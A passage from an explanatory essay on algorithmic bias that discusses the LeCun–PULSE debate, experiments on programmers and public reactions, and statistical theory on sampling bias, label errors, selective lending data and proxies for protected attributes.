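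That list is similar to what LeCun's critics were saying, but they still disagreed about how much each source contributes to bias. LeCun held that data had become the primary source because the technology had changed. Engineers used to choose features by hand and could build their own assumptions into them. A deep-learning system learns its features from raw pixels, so engineers' assumptions about features introduce less bias and the data matters more.

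This is a good argument about features, but it doesn't cover the objective function or deployment. El Mahdi El Mhamdi, another researcher, objected that two systems trained on the same American faces could favour different skin colours if one minimised average error and the other median error.

As a simplified example, suppose ten faces look identical once blurred. Seven have a skin brightness of 80 and three a brightness of 30, and the system must give one brightness for all of them. If the penalty is the squared error, the best answer is the mean, 65. If it is the absolute error, the best answer is the median, 80. El Mhamdi was therefore right that the penalty affects the result when the data stays the same. He also suggested that the absolute error might produce more Black faces, but in this example it produces a lighter face than the squared error does.

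LeCun's preferred remedy was to equalise how often the system sees each category during training. Alex Rubinsteyn replied that this is also an algorithmic choice. In the earlier example of a lender with 950 men and 50 women in its data, an engineer could include each woman's record 19 times, which looks like a change to the data, or multiply the penalty for each mistake about a woman by 19, which looks like a change to the algorithm. Both changes have the same effect on the total penalty that training minimises, so a disagreement about whether "the data" or "the algorithm" was at fault can be partly about words.

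The distinction between blaming the data and blaming the model has since become harder to draw, because one model may have generated another's training examples. *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (2026) extends the study of data quality to synthetic data and to labels and judgements produced by models.

PULSE's creators agreed with LeCun about the cause of the bias. According to The Batch's *Bias in Plain Sight, Apple's New AI, Amazon's Virtual Fitting Room*, they trained the system on a more diverse data set, and its accuracy with respect to race then ranged from 79% to 90%. They may well have been right about this system, but more varied data did not eliminate the errors.

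"Blame the data" works less well as a general rule. Stinson discusses the model the UK used to assign school-leaving grades in 2020, after cancelling exams because of the pandemic. The model relied heavily on each school's past results. If a school had never had a pupil with the top grade, A*, the model couldn't predict an A* for any current pupil, however good. The training data included every school's record, so no group was missing. Stinson concludes that the unfairness lay in how the model used those records to judge individuals.

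A system's goal can also cause bias. YouTube optimised its recommendations for engagement, such as watch time, and Stinson notes that critics blame this for steering viewers towards more radical videos. A perfect record of what people watched would only have helped the system to pursue the same goal. *How “Unbiased” AI Can Lead to Biased Outcomes*, a letter to readers of an AI newsletter after the dispute, makes a similar point using an imagined lending system built on purely unbiased data.

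Bias in labels is harder to fix with more data. Stinson criticises researchers who trained a program to predict "criminality" from the faces of people with and without convictions. A conviction depends on who commits crimes, but also on whom the police stop and whom a court believes. LeCun could fairly call this biased data, but adding more faces would not correct the labels, and the researchers still chose to build a program that judges people by their faces.

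Deployment can favour one side even when a system works as intended. Stinson gives the example of surveillance technology that many police forces can get but the communities they police cannot.

Someone who says "the data is biased" no longer believes that data is objective, but can still believe that algorithms are neutral by assuming that they only pass on what people put into them. LeCun's first tweet suggests this view, but his later list doesn't, because it includes choosing an objective function and deciding where to use the system, which people have to do.

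The computer scientist Charles Isbell still thought the emphasis on data was harmful, because "it moves responsibility away from the designer of an algorithm". A designer who expects the bias to be in the data has less reason to examine the design. The argument on Twitter did not settle whether biased data or biased programmers contribute more, a question researchers have tested in a randomised experiment. Gebru said she had better things to do than continue, and by the end of June Synced (2020) had reported that LeCun had left the site after an "acrimonious" exchange.

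### Who can change what

Stinson separates where in a system bias arises from who is responsible for it. Companies often treat these as one question. If the fault is in the data, whoever handles the data gets the blame, although that person may not have chosen the system's goal or customers.

The person who builds the model may not control the data either. In the survey by Holstein and colleagues, 65% of respondents said their team had some control over collecting or selecting data. The essay-marking engineer wanted better communication between the people who make those decisions and the people who build models. A data scientist at another company said of new data, "If it is available to us, we ingest it," so nobody there seemed to be deciding which data to collect.

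*Language technology practitioners as language managers* (Markl and McNulty, 2022) describes people who select recordings for speech recognition as "language policy arbiters", because their choices affect whose speech the product will recognize. Large companies train these systems partly on recordings of their own customers, so, as with the lending apps, people who can't afford the device are missing from the data. That gap comes from an earlier decision about whom the product is for, and the engineer who samples the recordings can't close it.

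The newer interviews suggest that developers mostly respond with technical methods they already use. When Boufaied and colleagues asked how teams handled fairness requirements, 14 of the 26 participants described technical work such as cleaning or balancing data, or adjusting the model. Only two described supervisors or other stakeholders overseeing the work. Nine said that technical or subject experts interpreted the requirements, and four mentioned managers or other leaders. Ten said their organisation had no official record of such requirements.

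These answers show that the daily work of fairness falls largely to people who can rebalance a data set but probably can't tell the company to give up a profitable product. The answers don't establish who has the authority to change a product's goal. A founder and developer told Malone-Gawu that developers are "only one piece of the puzzle" and that fairness depends on what a company values.

The same division affects which complaints a team treats as bugs. Many teams in the 2019 study learned about serious unfairness only after releasing a product, from customers or the press. "You'll know if there's fairness issues if someone raises hell online," one software engineer said. Teams then had to decide whether a complaint was a one-off or a sign of a wider fault. A manager of a translation system said that having a hundred examples of a problem would make it much easier to persuade colleagues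 to fix it.

Several teams preferred small patches, such as blocking a particular output, because a deeper change might have side effects. Some of the patches caused new unfairness to other users.

This process suits a complaint that a captioner labels female doctors as nurses, because someone can reproduce the error, count it and check that it has gone. Markl and McNulty say some companies sell software that ranks job applicants partly by their voices. If the complaint is that this software understands some accents badly, an engineer can record the error and add more speakers to the training data. But if an applicant objects to employers judging people by how they speak, there is no wrong output to correct, and adding speakers would only make the software better at doing what the applicant objects to.

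## Experiments on engineers and on public reactions to algorithms

The Twitter argument about PULSE left open whether biased data or biased programmers do more to make a system unfair. Interviews can't settle this because they can't show what the same engineers would have built from different data. A team at Columbia University studied the question by randomly assigning engineers different data and comparing their models. Psychologists have studied how people react when they think an unfair decision came from a machine.

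### One task for 400 engineers

Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, asked each of about 400 engineers to write a program that predicts people's maths scores from the biographical details on a job application, and then apply it to 20,000 people who were not in the training data. The scores came from an international survey of adult skills in which everyone takes a standardised test, so the researchers could check every prediction.

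The researchers assigned each engineer at random to one of four groups:

- The control group received a biased sample, with the kind of gaps that real data sets often have.
- Another group received a representative sample.
- A third group received the biased sample and a non-technical reminder that algorithms can be biased.
- The last group received the biased sample, the reminder, and a jargon-free paper on how to correct for a skewed sample.

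Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) had registered a plan for the experiment, also titled *Biased Programmers?*, in which they called the biased sample a "dataset of convenience". The sample contained people who fitted social stereotypes about who is good at maths, and its omissions disadvantaged women.

Within each group, the researchers also varied the rewards. For most of the engineers, the task was graded homework. The plan assigned each student one of two accuracy levels required to pass and one of two amounts of extra credit for the same improvement. Everyone's predictions were scored on a representative population, so a student whose model misjudged women lost marks. A company that tests its model on the same lopsided mix of people it trained on, as in the loan-scoring example, doesn't face that pressure.

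The test data also included pairs of people who were identical except for their gender. If a program predicts 270 points for the man and 262 for the woman, its use of gender has lowered her prediction by 8 points. This comparison can't detect a program that ignores gender but underrates women based on their occupations, because both people in a pair have the same occupation. Comparing predictions with real maths scores can show whether a program underrates women, whatever the cause.

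About four-fifths of the engineers were taking a machine-learning course at a large research university. Their median work experience was eight months, though 31% had worked as software engineers for a household-name company. The rest were American freelancers with a median of about three years' experience. The published numbers are not quite consistent. Cowgill and colleagues say they recruited 60 freelancers, who made up 20% of the subjects, which implies 300 engineers. But 8.2 million predictions at 20,000 each would take 410 engineers, and 60 is about 15% of that. The plan had been to hire 200 professional developers. With 60 freelancers on either count, the results are mostly about people at the start of their careers.

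### Better data and harder work

Engineers with representative data built less biased models, and Cowgill and colleagues conclude that most biased predictions come from biased training data. Their four-page workshop summary shows which cause had the larger effect, but it doesn't give the effects in test-score points, so readers can't tell how inaccurate the control group's models were for women.

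A third of the improvement came through the engineers' behaviour. Those with representative data spent more hours on the task and responded more strongly to higher rewards. The researchers explain that an hour of work improves the model more when the data is representative. Suppose an extra evening cuts a model's error by three points if the sample is representative, but by only one point if it isn't, because the engineer is fitting the model more closely to the wrong people. An engineer who needs at least a two-point gain to give up an evening will keep working only if the sample is representative.

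A company that replaces the data in a finished product to fix it may therefore benefit less than the experiment suggests. If the engineers have moved on and someone only retrains the old model, the company could miss the gains that came from the engineers' extra work.

Paula Klein, who summarised a talk by Cowgill for an MIT research group, writes that biased data and biased programmers both affected the outcomes. But Klein attributes the outcomes to the interaction of data, effort and incentives, which has little to do with prejudice.

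The evidence on prejudice is weaker, because researchers can't assign an engineer's gender or attitudes at random. Cowgill and colleagues compared engineers by gender, ethnicity and score on an implicit association test, which uses reaction times to measure how closely people associate men or women with careers. They found no evidence that women, minority engineers or those with low implicit bias scores wrote less biased programs. Only roughly 20 of the engineers (about 5%) were Black or Latino, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference for them.

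Engineers did differ in which mistakes they made. Two men's errors were more likely to coincide, so averaging a man's predictions with a woman's improved accuracy more than averaging two men's. If each engineer's predictions have a typical error of σ, and ρ is the correlation between the two engineers' errors, the typical error of their average is

σ × √((1 + ρ)/2).

If two predictions each have a typical error of 10 points, their average is typically off by about 8.9 points when the correlation between their errors is 0.6, and by about 7.1 when there is no correlation. (These correlations are invented.) A mixed team can therefore be more accurate even if its members are individually no less biased than anyone else. VentureBeat misread the paper and had to correct its headline.

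The design also limited how much bias a programmer could introduce. The researchers chose the goal, the label and the people whom the program would score. Of the five sources of bias that LeCun listed in 2020, the engineers mainly controlled the features and the type of model. The experiment did not test decisions such as an executive's choice to sell software that ranks job applicants by their voices. The result shows that data matters more than the programmer when the goal is reasonable and the label is sound, which is a narrower conclusion than "bias comes from data".

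### Reminders and guidance

Reminding engineers about bias made their models more accurate, but mostly by reducing variance. When statisticians compare predictions with true scores, they split the error into two parts:

average squared error = bias² + variance.

Bias here means statistical bias, which is the average error. Variance measures how widely the errors scatter around that average. Suppose a model predicts three women's scores 0, 10 and 20 points too low. Its bias is 10 points and its average squared error is about 167. If a more careful engineer's model predicts the scores 8, 10 and 12 points too low, the average squared error falls to about 103, but the predictions for women are still 10 points too low on average.

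Cowgill and colleagues don't explain in their summary why the reminder worked this way. It may have made engineers check their work and avoid wild predictions without telling them who was missing from the sample or how much to adjust, in which case the skewed sample would still skew their predictions.

The technical paper did offer ways to adjust. One method it draws on gives under-represented people more weight, as in the earlier example of the lender with few women in its data. Another creates artificial examples of an under-represented group by blending real ones.

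Engineers who understood this guidance reduced bias, but most didn't understand it, and their models were worse than those of engineers who had received only the reminder. Cowgill and Dell'Acqua had anticipated in their plan that programmers might misunderstand the methods, ignore them or implement them wrongly. An engineer who struggles with an unfamiliar technique also has less time for the rest of the assignment. The successes are hard to interpret too, because the engineers who understood the guidance weren't chosen at random and may have been better programmers to begin with.

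No group received anything designed to change whether its members believed that data is objective. The reminder came closest, because taking it seriously meant doubting the data. If misplaced trust in the data were the main obstacle to fixing bias, the reminder should have reduced bias more than it did. But many of these engineers probably already knew that a sample can be skewed, and if so, they had little misplaced trust for it to reduce.

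### A better sample, not a bigger one

This experiment doesn't support the belief that more data is better, though supporters of that belief could easily cite it. The control group and the group with better data were meant to differ in who was in their samples. Cowgill and Dell'Acqua describe the biased sample as "similar" to the representative one apart from its selection bias, but neither the plan nor the later summary gives the sample sizes. If the researchers made the biased sample by deleting people, it was also smaller, and part of the benefit of the better data could have come from its size. Even then, the experiment wouldn't test the belief, because nobody received a larger sample with the same gaps.

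The result does support the essay-marking engineer in the 2019 interviews, who wanted data with better coverage. But representative data helped in the experiment partly because a maths test has right answers. Such data would not have fixed biased labels, such as the raters' opinions in Suresh and Guttag's hiring example.

### Less outrage at machines

The public's belief that algorithms are neutral can have effects even if no engineer shares it, because companies respond to public anger. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) reports eight studies of how people react to gender discrimination in hiring. In the first, 240 Americans recruited online read about either a human recruiter or an algorithm that rated CVs from one to five stars and discriminated against women. They then rated how prejudiced the motive was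 and how objective and discriminatory the decisions were.

The researchers based the story on a program that Amazon developed and then scrapped. It penalised CVs that contained phrases such as "women's chess club captain", though Amazon said it had never used the program.

Across the studies, people were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did, and less likely to hold the company responsible or find it legally liable. Bigman and colleagues attribute this to motive, arguing that people think prejudice requires a mind and don't believe an algorithm has one. Companies also got less credit when an algorithm reduced inequality between men and women than when employees did.

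One study sampled more than 150 people who worked for technology firms in Norway. Even those who said they knew more about AI were less outraged by an algorithm's discrimination than by a person's. This result is the most relevant to engineers' beliefs, but it comes from the only one of the eight studies that the researchers did not register in advance. In another study, people were angrier when they learned that the algorithm's programmers were men at a company known for sexism.

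These people were right that software has no prejudice of its own, but that doesn't make the company less responsible, because the company chose the program and could have tested it.

Weaker outrage could also affect what engineers fix. Many of the teams interviewed in 2019 learned about serious unfairness only when customers or journalists complained. If discrimination by software angers people less, those teams may hear about less of it. This is a guess, because people paid 50 cents to read a short story about strangers may react differently from an applicant whom a program has just rejected.

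### How an unequal result comes to look fair

People may instead trust algorithms because they expect them to treat everyone equally. Bonezzi and Ostinelli (2021) found in *Can algorithms legitimize discrimination?* that people are less likely to see bias in an unequal outcome when an algorithm produced it, because they assume that an algorithm ignores who someone is and applies the same rules to everybody. Members of stigmatised groups made this assumption too.

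In these experiments, trust in the algorithm also made people more willing to endorse stereotypes and less willing to act against potentially discriminatory outcomes. This could happen when a lending app applies one rule to everyone but underrates women whose family income shows up only on their husbands' phones. A person who trusts the app because it treats everyone alike will see it reject more women than men and wrongly conclude that women are worse borrowers.

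Some of the lenders Smith interviewed trusted their own products for much the same reason. The experiments suggest that many people outside the industry would find this reasoning convincing, and that companies therefore have an incentive to use it whether or not their engineers agree.

Trust in algorithms can also help people whom human decision-makers treat badly. In field experiments on hiring, Mallory Avery found that AI assessment narrowed the gap between men's and women's application completion rates. Survey answers suggested that more women finished because they expected bias from human evaluators. Their greater trust in the AI seems to have been justified in this setting. Giving evaluators the applicants' AI scores closed a gender gap in their assessments, and according to Avery, the AI tool would have had to be substantially biased against women to leave the employer with less gender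 diversity than it had without AI.

### Contrary results

Not every study has found that people excuse algorithms. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reports four studies with 1,252 participants, who saw an algorithm as more motivated by sexism than a human who had done the same thing. Bigman also led the eight studies that found the opposite, so rivalry between laboratories is unlikely to explain the difference. The later result comes from a conference poster whose abstract doesn't describe the materials, which makes it hard to say what changed. People may have learned from news coverage to expect sexism from algorithms, or the stories used in the two sets of studies may have differed in an important detail.

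The comparison people have in mind also affects their answers. University of Exeter's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making* describes a study in which researchers asked people about the risk of discrimination in public-sector hiring. People who thought about human decisions before AI viewed AI more favourably, while those who thought about AI first became more critical of human decision-makers. Since the order of the questions can change people's answers, it is too simple to say that the public thinks algorithms are neutral.

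### Arguments that change managers' minds

In *The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz (2020) came closer to testing whether beliefs change what companies do. They showed business decision-makers randomly chosen arguments about AI and fairness. Those who read that algorithmic bias is inescapable tended to abandon AI for manual review, even when the AI reduced gender and racial disparities and even when engineers could feasibly have made it fairer. They also expected more lawsuits and bad publicity. Arguments that compared AI with the existing process had the opposite effect.

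The researchers also tested the effect of giving the arguments a "scientific veneer". This changed managers' behaviour, but it did not help arguments for AI any more than arguments against it, so an air of objectivity can evidently help either side.

This is some of the best evidence that beliefs about algorithmic bias affect decisions, since the researchers assigned the arguments at random. It also shows that losing trust in algorithms doesn't necessarily lead to fairer treatment. A manager who concludes that every algorithm is hopelessly biased may hand the decision to people who are more biased. But these managers were choosing whether to use a system. An engineer who reads the same arguments while building one might test it more carefully.

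## Statistical theory: which errors more data reduces

Whether more data makes a system more accurate or fairer depends partly on what causes its errors. More examples reduce the errors that come from having too few, but do little about errors that come from missing variables, an unrepresentative sample or wrong labels. When the sample is unrepresentative or the labels are wrong, more examples can also make a wrong answer look more certain.

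### Three sources of error

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, asked why a model makes more mistakes about one group of people than another. They split a group's average error into three parts:

error = noise + bias + variance.

Variance is error that comes from chance differences in the training sample, and more examples reduce it. If a lender retrained its model on a different set of borrowers, some predictions would change, usually most for groups with few borrowers. When the data include only 50 women, two unexpected defaults raise their default rate by four percentage points.

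In this formula, bias is the error that remains after averaging out chance differences between samples, because the model is too simple for the pattern. Suppose men's risk falls steadily as their monthly income rises, but many of the women are seasonal traders whose risk depends on the time of year. A model that can only fit a straight line from income to risk will predict men's risk more accurately, however many traders are in its training data, so the lender needs a more flexible model.

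Noise is the error that even the best possible model would make with the variables it has, so collecting the same variables from more people does not reduce it. For example, if a family's income shows up only on the husband's phone, data from a million more phones would not help a lender judge the wife. The lender would have to measure something else about her.

The gap in a model's error between two groups is the sum of the differences in their noise, bias and variance. For yes-or-no predictions, the terms need extra weights. The differences can partly cancel, so a small gap doesn't prove that the model serves both groups as well as it could.

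### A gap that stops closing

Suppose group A supplies 90,000 examples and group B supplies 10,000. Even the best possible model would be wrong for 10% of group A and 15% of group B. Having only *n* examples from a group adds 1,000/√*n* percentage points to the error rate for that group. The numbers are invented, but Chen and colleagues fitted curves of this general shape to real data.

| Examples from A and B | Error for A | Error for B | Gap in points |
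|---|---|---|---|
| 90,000 and 10,000 | 13.3% | 25.0% | 11.7 |
| 900,000 and 100,000 | 11.1% | 18.2% | 7.1 |
| 90,000 and 90,000 | 13.3% | 18.3% | 5.0 |
| Unlimited | 10.0% | 15.0% | 5.0 |

Collecting ten times as much data helps both groups and reduces the gap from 11.7 points to 7.1. This supports the belief that more data makes a system fairer, but adding 80,000 examples from group B alone reduces the gap further, to 5 points, with less than a tenth as many new examples.

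If both groups keep growing in the same proportion, the gap never falls below 5 points. The developer could reduce it further by collecting far more examples from B than from A, but only by leaving the predictions for A worse than they need to be. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that when the noise differs between two groups, no model can have equal expected errors for both unless it gets new information or does worse than the best possible model.

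More data can even widen the gap between groups. If the two floors were swapped, to 15% for A and 10% for B, the error rates would start at 18.3% for A and 20% for B. Ten times the data would reduce them to 16.1% and 13.2%, so the gap would grow from 1.7 points to 2.9, although both rates would fall.

The example also assumes that a model learns nothing about one group from the other. Chen and colleagues found in preliminary tests that separate models for each group had higher error rates for both, because each had less data to learn from.

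The main tests by Chen and colleagues show why a developer needs to know the source of a gap in error rates. They used 32,561 census records to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. The model missed 45% of the women who earned that much and 39% of the men, and they estimated that unlimited data would narrow this gap from 6 points to about 4. The model also wrongly predicted a high income for 11% of the lower-earning men and 3% of the lower-earning women, and they expected this gap to stay at about 8 points even with more of the same data.

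Among people in executive or managerial jobs, the model missed 41% of the high-earning women but only 16% of the high-earning men. Chen and colleagues suggest that the available variables explain male managers' pay better than female managers' pay, and that dividing "manager" into more specific jobs might help.

The smallest groups don't always have the worst predictions. In a test on hospital records from 25,879 intensive-care patients, 71% of the patients were white and 3% were Hispanic, but the model that predicted deaths had its lowest error for Hispanic patients. Group size would therefore have been a poor guide to which groups needed more data.

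### When the sample leans one way

Chen and colleagues set aside the problems of where the data came from and past discrimination in the labels. Their formula applies when each new example comes from the same population that the model will serve. In *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, statistician Xiao-Li Meng (2018) shows how inaccurate even a simple average can be when this isn't true.

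Suppose a population has *N* people and a company has records on *n* of them. The error in the company's average is

average in the records − average in the population = *ρ* × √((*N* − *n*)/*n*) × *σ*.

The last term, *σ*, is the outcome's standard deviation, which measures how much the outcome varies from person to person. The first, *ρ*, is the correlation across the whole population between a person's outcome and whether the company has a record of them. If people with high values are more likely to be in the records, *ρ* is positive and the company's average is too high.

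Meng's identity follows from algebra. Let *R* be 1 for each person in the records and 0 for everyone else, and let *f* = *n*/*N* be the share of the population in the records. The difference between the two averages equals the covariance of *R* and the outcome, divided by *f*. That covariance is *ρ* × *σ* × √(*f*(1 − *f*)), and dividing it by *f* gives the identity. It is exact for any data set whose recorded values are correct.

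Suppose a country has 10 million adults, half of whom have savings. A company's app has reached a million of them, including 11.5% of the adults with savings and 8.5% of those without. The correlation between having savings and using the app is only 0.05. The standard deviation is 0.5, so the error is 0.05 × 3 × 0.5 = 0.075. The company will estimate that 57.5% of adults have savings, when 50% do.

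A random sample of about 44 adults (*f*/(1 − *f*) ÷ *ρ*²) would typically be wrong by the same amount. But someone who surveyed 44 people would know the answer was rough. The usual formula for a million records gives a margin of error of 0.1 points, so the company would be very confident in a figure that is 7.5 points too high. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves".

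Random sampling works well because it keeps the correlation close to zero. Meng compares it to tasting soup. If the cook has stirred the pot properly, one spoonful is enough, whatever the size of the pot.

Suppose the company grows to two million records through the same app, reaching 23% of adults with savings and 17% of those without. Its estimate that 57.5% have savings will be no more accurate than before, because the rise in the correlation from 0.05 to 0.075 cancels the benefit of the extra records. If the new users had included enough people without savings to keep the correlation at 0.05, the error would have fallen to 5 points. Project DISCO's claim that a larger data set gets closer to the truth is correct only if the extra data doesn't make the correlation rise too fast.

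The company can't work out the correlation from its own records, because everyone in them has the same value of *R*. It needs outside information about the people it missed. An engineer could examine all two million records and find nothing wrong.

The loss is greatest in large populations. With a correlation of 0.05, records on half the population are worth at most 400 random draws, even if that half is 115 million American voters. Meng used a large survey from the 2016 presidential election to estimate a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting that support in the survey. Even at that level, answers from 2.3 million people would be worth only about 400 random ones.

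Meng's identity applies to averages, while most machine-learning systems make predictions about individuals. *The Data Addition Dilemma* (2024) uses the identity to explain why adding training data can mislead a developer. But a predictive model can sometimes predict well from a skewed sample that would make an average badly wrong.

### Vaccination surveys

Researchers can rarely calculate the correlation, because doing so requires the true figure for the whole population. COVID-19 vaccination in the United States was an exception, because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) compiled counts of first doses from state and local offices. In *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021), Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, including Meng, compared those counts with three online surveys of adults.

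| Survey | Typical number of responses | Error in mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 per round | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 per round | 4.2 points |

The CDC's figure fell within the Axios-Ipsos survey's margin of error in 10 rounds out of 11. In April 2021, the Facebook survey's estimate was about as accurate as one from a random sample of fewer than ten people.

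The Facebook survey invited active Facebook users and adjusted their answers for age and gender, but not for education or race. Adults with no education beyond high school were 39% of the population but 21% of the adjusted sample, and they were less likely to be vaccinated. Adjusting for known differences also can't remove differences that nobody has measured. The Census Bureau did adjust for education and race, but its vaccination estimate was still more than ten points too high in late May.

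Ipsos recruited people by post and gave tablets and internet access to people who had none at home. Bradley and colleagues readjusted one round of its survey using only age and gender, and the estimate was 2 points too high, compared with 11 points for the Facebook survey in the same period. So most of its advantage over the Facebook survey probably came from recruiting people carefully. But being small doesn't make a survey accurate, since two of the three other small or medium-sized surveys they examined also missed the CDC's figure.

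Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), who designed the Facebook survey, replied to an earlier draft in *Big data, big problems*. They accept that the survey overestimated vaccination but say they built it to detect outbreaks and compare places. An error that is about the same in every state doesn't change the states' ranking. They calculate that ranking the states equally well would have taken a random sample of nearly 4,000 people in late March and 15,000 to 20,000 by the summer. They also object that Meng's identity doesn't separate a skewed sample from inaccurate answers.

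Bradley and colleagues reply in part that both large surveys also exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising, and that the Facebook team had published national estimates despite its stated aims. Still, Reinhart and Tibshirani are right that a data set can be bad for one purpose and good for another. A lender whose data overstated everyone's risk by the same amount could still rank applicants correctly. Comparing women with men is less reliable, because the error must be about the same for both, and a skewed sample gives no reason to expect that.

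### Wrong labels

Meng's identity assumes that the recorded values are correct. If some labels are wrong, the effect of more data depends on whether the mistakes are random.

*Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025) gives a formula for random mistakes in yes-or-no labels. If each label has a probability *η* of being flipped, then *D* examples are worth about

*D* × (1 − 2*η*)²

correctly labelled ones. With 10% of labels flipped, 100,000 examples are worth 64,000, so a developer could make up for the mistakes by collecting about 56% more data. With 25% flipped, the developer would need four times as much. At 50% the labels contain no information, and no amount of data would help.

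The formula does not cover every kind of damage to data. In experiments with corrupted data, *Navigating Data Corruption in Machine Learning* (2024) found that a larger sample could not fully restore the lost performance.

Mistakes that consistently fall in one direction don't cancel out. Suppose 10% of a lender's female customers default, but its software also records a default when a woman repays from a relative's account, so the records show 15%. With 100 women in the data, the lender would typically estimate a default rate within 7 points of 15%, a range that includes the true 10%. With a million women, the range would shrink to between 14.9% and 15.1%, and the lender would wrongly rule out the true rate.

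This is why adding more women to the data didn't help the engineer in Suresh and Guttag's story about hiring. Testing on held-out examples wouldn't have revealed the problem either, because the same raters had labelled them.

Adding variables can also do harm when the label is wrong. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) describes a widely held view that designers of risk scores should use all the data they have. The usual argument is that a helpful variable will improve the predictions and the algorithm will ignore a useless one. This is a form of the belief that more data is better, and both scholars and companies hold it.

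The main example is software that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime. It is usually trained to predict a new arrest, because nobody has a record of every crime. Suppose two people were each arrested twice last year. One lives in a heavily policed area, where half of all offences lead to an arrest, and the other lives where a tenth do. The first probably committed about 4 offences and the second about 20.

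Suppose also that the average person in the data commits 8 offences a year, and that next year each of these two will move halfway towards that average. The first will commit 6 offences and be arrested 3 times, and the second will commit 14 and be arrested 1.4 times on average. (These numbers are invented.) A model that includes the neighbourhood will correctly predict more arrests for the first person. A judge who reads that prediction as a forecast of crime will wrongly think the first person is more dangerous.

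Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that models of this kind predict the true outcome better without a variable if, among people who are alike on the other variables, it is related to the label in one direction and to the true outcome in the other. Leaving it out still makes predictions of the label worse. If the label differs from the truth only by independent random noise, extra variables generally still help.

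The rule is hard to apply, because developers who had a good measure of the true outcome would usually train on that instead. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had real arrest records but had to simulate offending. Developers therefore need a theory of how the labels came about. Chris Anderson had said that large data sets made such theories unnecessary. A label based on health-care costs instead of medical need raises the same difficulty.

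### Loans that nobody made

Because a lender sees repayment only from people it accepted, its decisions can create a feedback loop.

Suppose an app has lent to ten market traders, and two of them defaulted. The true default rate among traders is 8%, so two or more defaults in ten loans would happen by chance about one time in five. The app now estimates traders' risk at 20%, above its 10% cut-off, so it refuses all traders from then on. Even if the company collects data from a million other borrowers, its estimate for traders will still be based on the same ten people.

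If none of the ten had defaulted, the app would have estimated the risk at 0% and lent to more traders, and their repayments would soon have corrected the estimate. So the lender tends to discover when it has underestimated a group's risk, but not when it has overestimated it, because it only gets repayment data from people it decides to lend to.

*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) simulated a lender that repeatedly scored new applicants, saw repayment outcomes only for those it accepted, and retrained its model on all of its past borrowers. The model improved as its data grew over 500 rounds, but it stayed worse than a model that also learned whether the rejected applicants would have repaid. On average, the share of bad loans among the applicants it would approve was about 6 percentage points higher. The better model also had more examples, but its results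 had levelled off after 100 rounds, so the number of examples probably wasn't the main reason for the gap.

The simulated lender would also have overestimated how well its model worked. Tests on past borrowers suggested that only 1.4% of the loans the model approved would go bad. Among a representative set of applicants, about 21% did. Data on more borrowers of the same kind would have made the 1.4% estimate more precise, but it would still have been too low.

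How much damage the loop does depends on why the lender refused people. Some kinds of model can still learn the right relationship between their variables and repayment if every decision depended only on those variables and the lender accepted at least a few people of each type. If it accepted nobody of a given type, the model's predictions for that type are guesses. The problem is worse if staff overrule the score for reasons nobody writes down, because the lender then can't correct for them. Staff may have done this to the high-scoring women Lucy described to Smith.

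### Lending at random

The most direct remedy is to make some small loans "largely randomly", as several companies in Smith's study described. In Meng's terms, a random decision keeps the correlation between being in the data and repaying close to zero. The lender also learns about people its rules would have refused.

Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain, gave Kozodoi and colleagues data on 39,579 applicants it had accepted in the usual way and 1,967 it had approved at random. Borrowers fell at least three months behind on 39% of the loans made in the usual way and 66% of the random loans. The random sample was much better evidence about the whole pool of applicants, although it was only a twentieth as large.

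Random lending is expensive, and it can hurt people who borrow money they can't repay. At the usual rate of bad loans, Monedo would have had about 530 fewer among those 1,967 customers. A lender could limit the losses and the harm by approving only one in every hundred applicants it would otherwise refuse and keeping the loans small. It would then count each of these borrowers 100 times in training and testing.

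Kozodoi and colleagues also tried an alternative to making more random loans, in which a model guessed how some of the rejected applicants would have behaved. In the simulation, this recovered about a quarter of the loss. They concluded that using rejected applicants to improve training had modest potential, and that using them to estimate a model's performance more accurately was more promising.

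Random loans still miss people who never installed the app, and they don't correct repayments mislabeled as defaults. If "largely randomly" means that staff quietly excluded people who looked unreliable, the lender has reintroduced the selection bias it was trying to remove.

### When more data does help

The belief that more examples make a system more accurate is correct under these conditions:

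- The new examples resemble the people the system will serve, or differ from them only in ways that the model's variables capture.
- The labels measure the right outcome, or the mistakes in them are random.
- A shortage of examples still causes a substantial part of the error.

A developer can check the last condition by training the model on a quarter of the data, then half, then all of it, and plotting the error for each group. If the error for women is still falling at the full dataset, data on more women will probably help. If it has levelled off, the developer should look for new variables or a better model. Checking the other conditions requires outside evidence, such as a random sample or someone who knows how the labels were made, because the curve can look just as good when the sample is skewed or the labels are faulty.

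The belief that more data makes a system fairer holds only when the unfairness consists of worse predictions for a group with too few examples, as with the smile detector in Suresh and Guttag's story. The app that correctly predicted higher default rates for underpaid women would not have become fairer with more data, because it had no prediction error to reduce.

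## Statistical theory: why omitting gender or race does not settle fairness

Withholding gender from a lending model does not guarantee that the model can't use gender or that it can't discriminate. Lenders who regard such a model as fair reason that if it isn't given gender, it can't use gender, and therefore can't discriminate. People make the same argument about race. Many companies do withhold the protected attribute, but that alone doesn't support either conclusion.

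### Using gender without seeing it

The first conclusion fails because other data can act as proxies for gender or race. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) lists postal codes, surnames and occupations. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) adds names on CVs and combinations of facts such as a person's browsing history.

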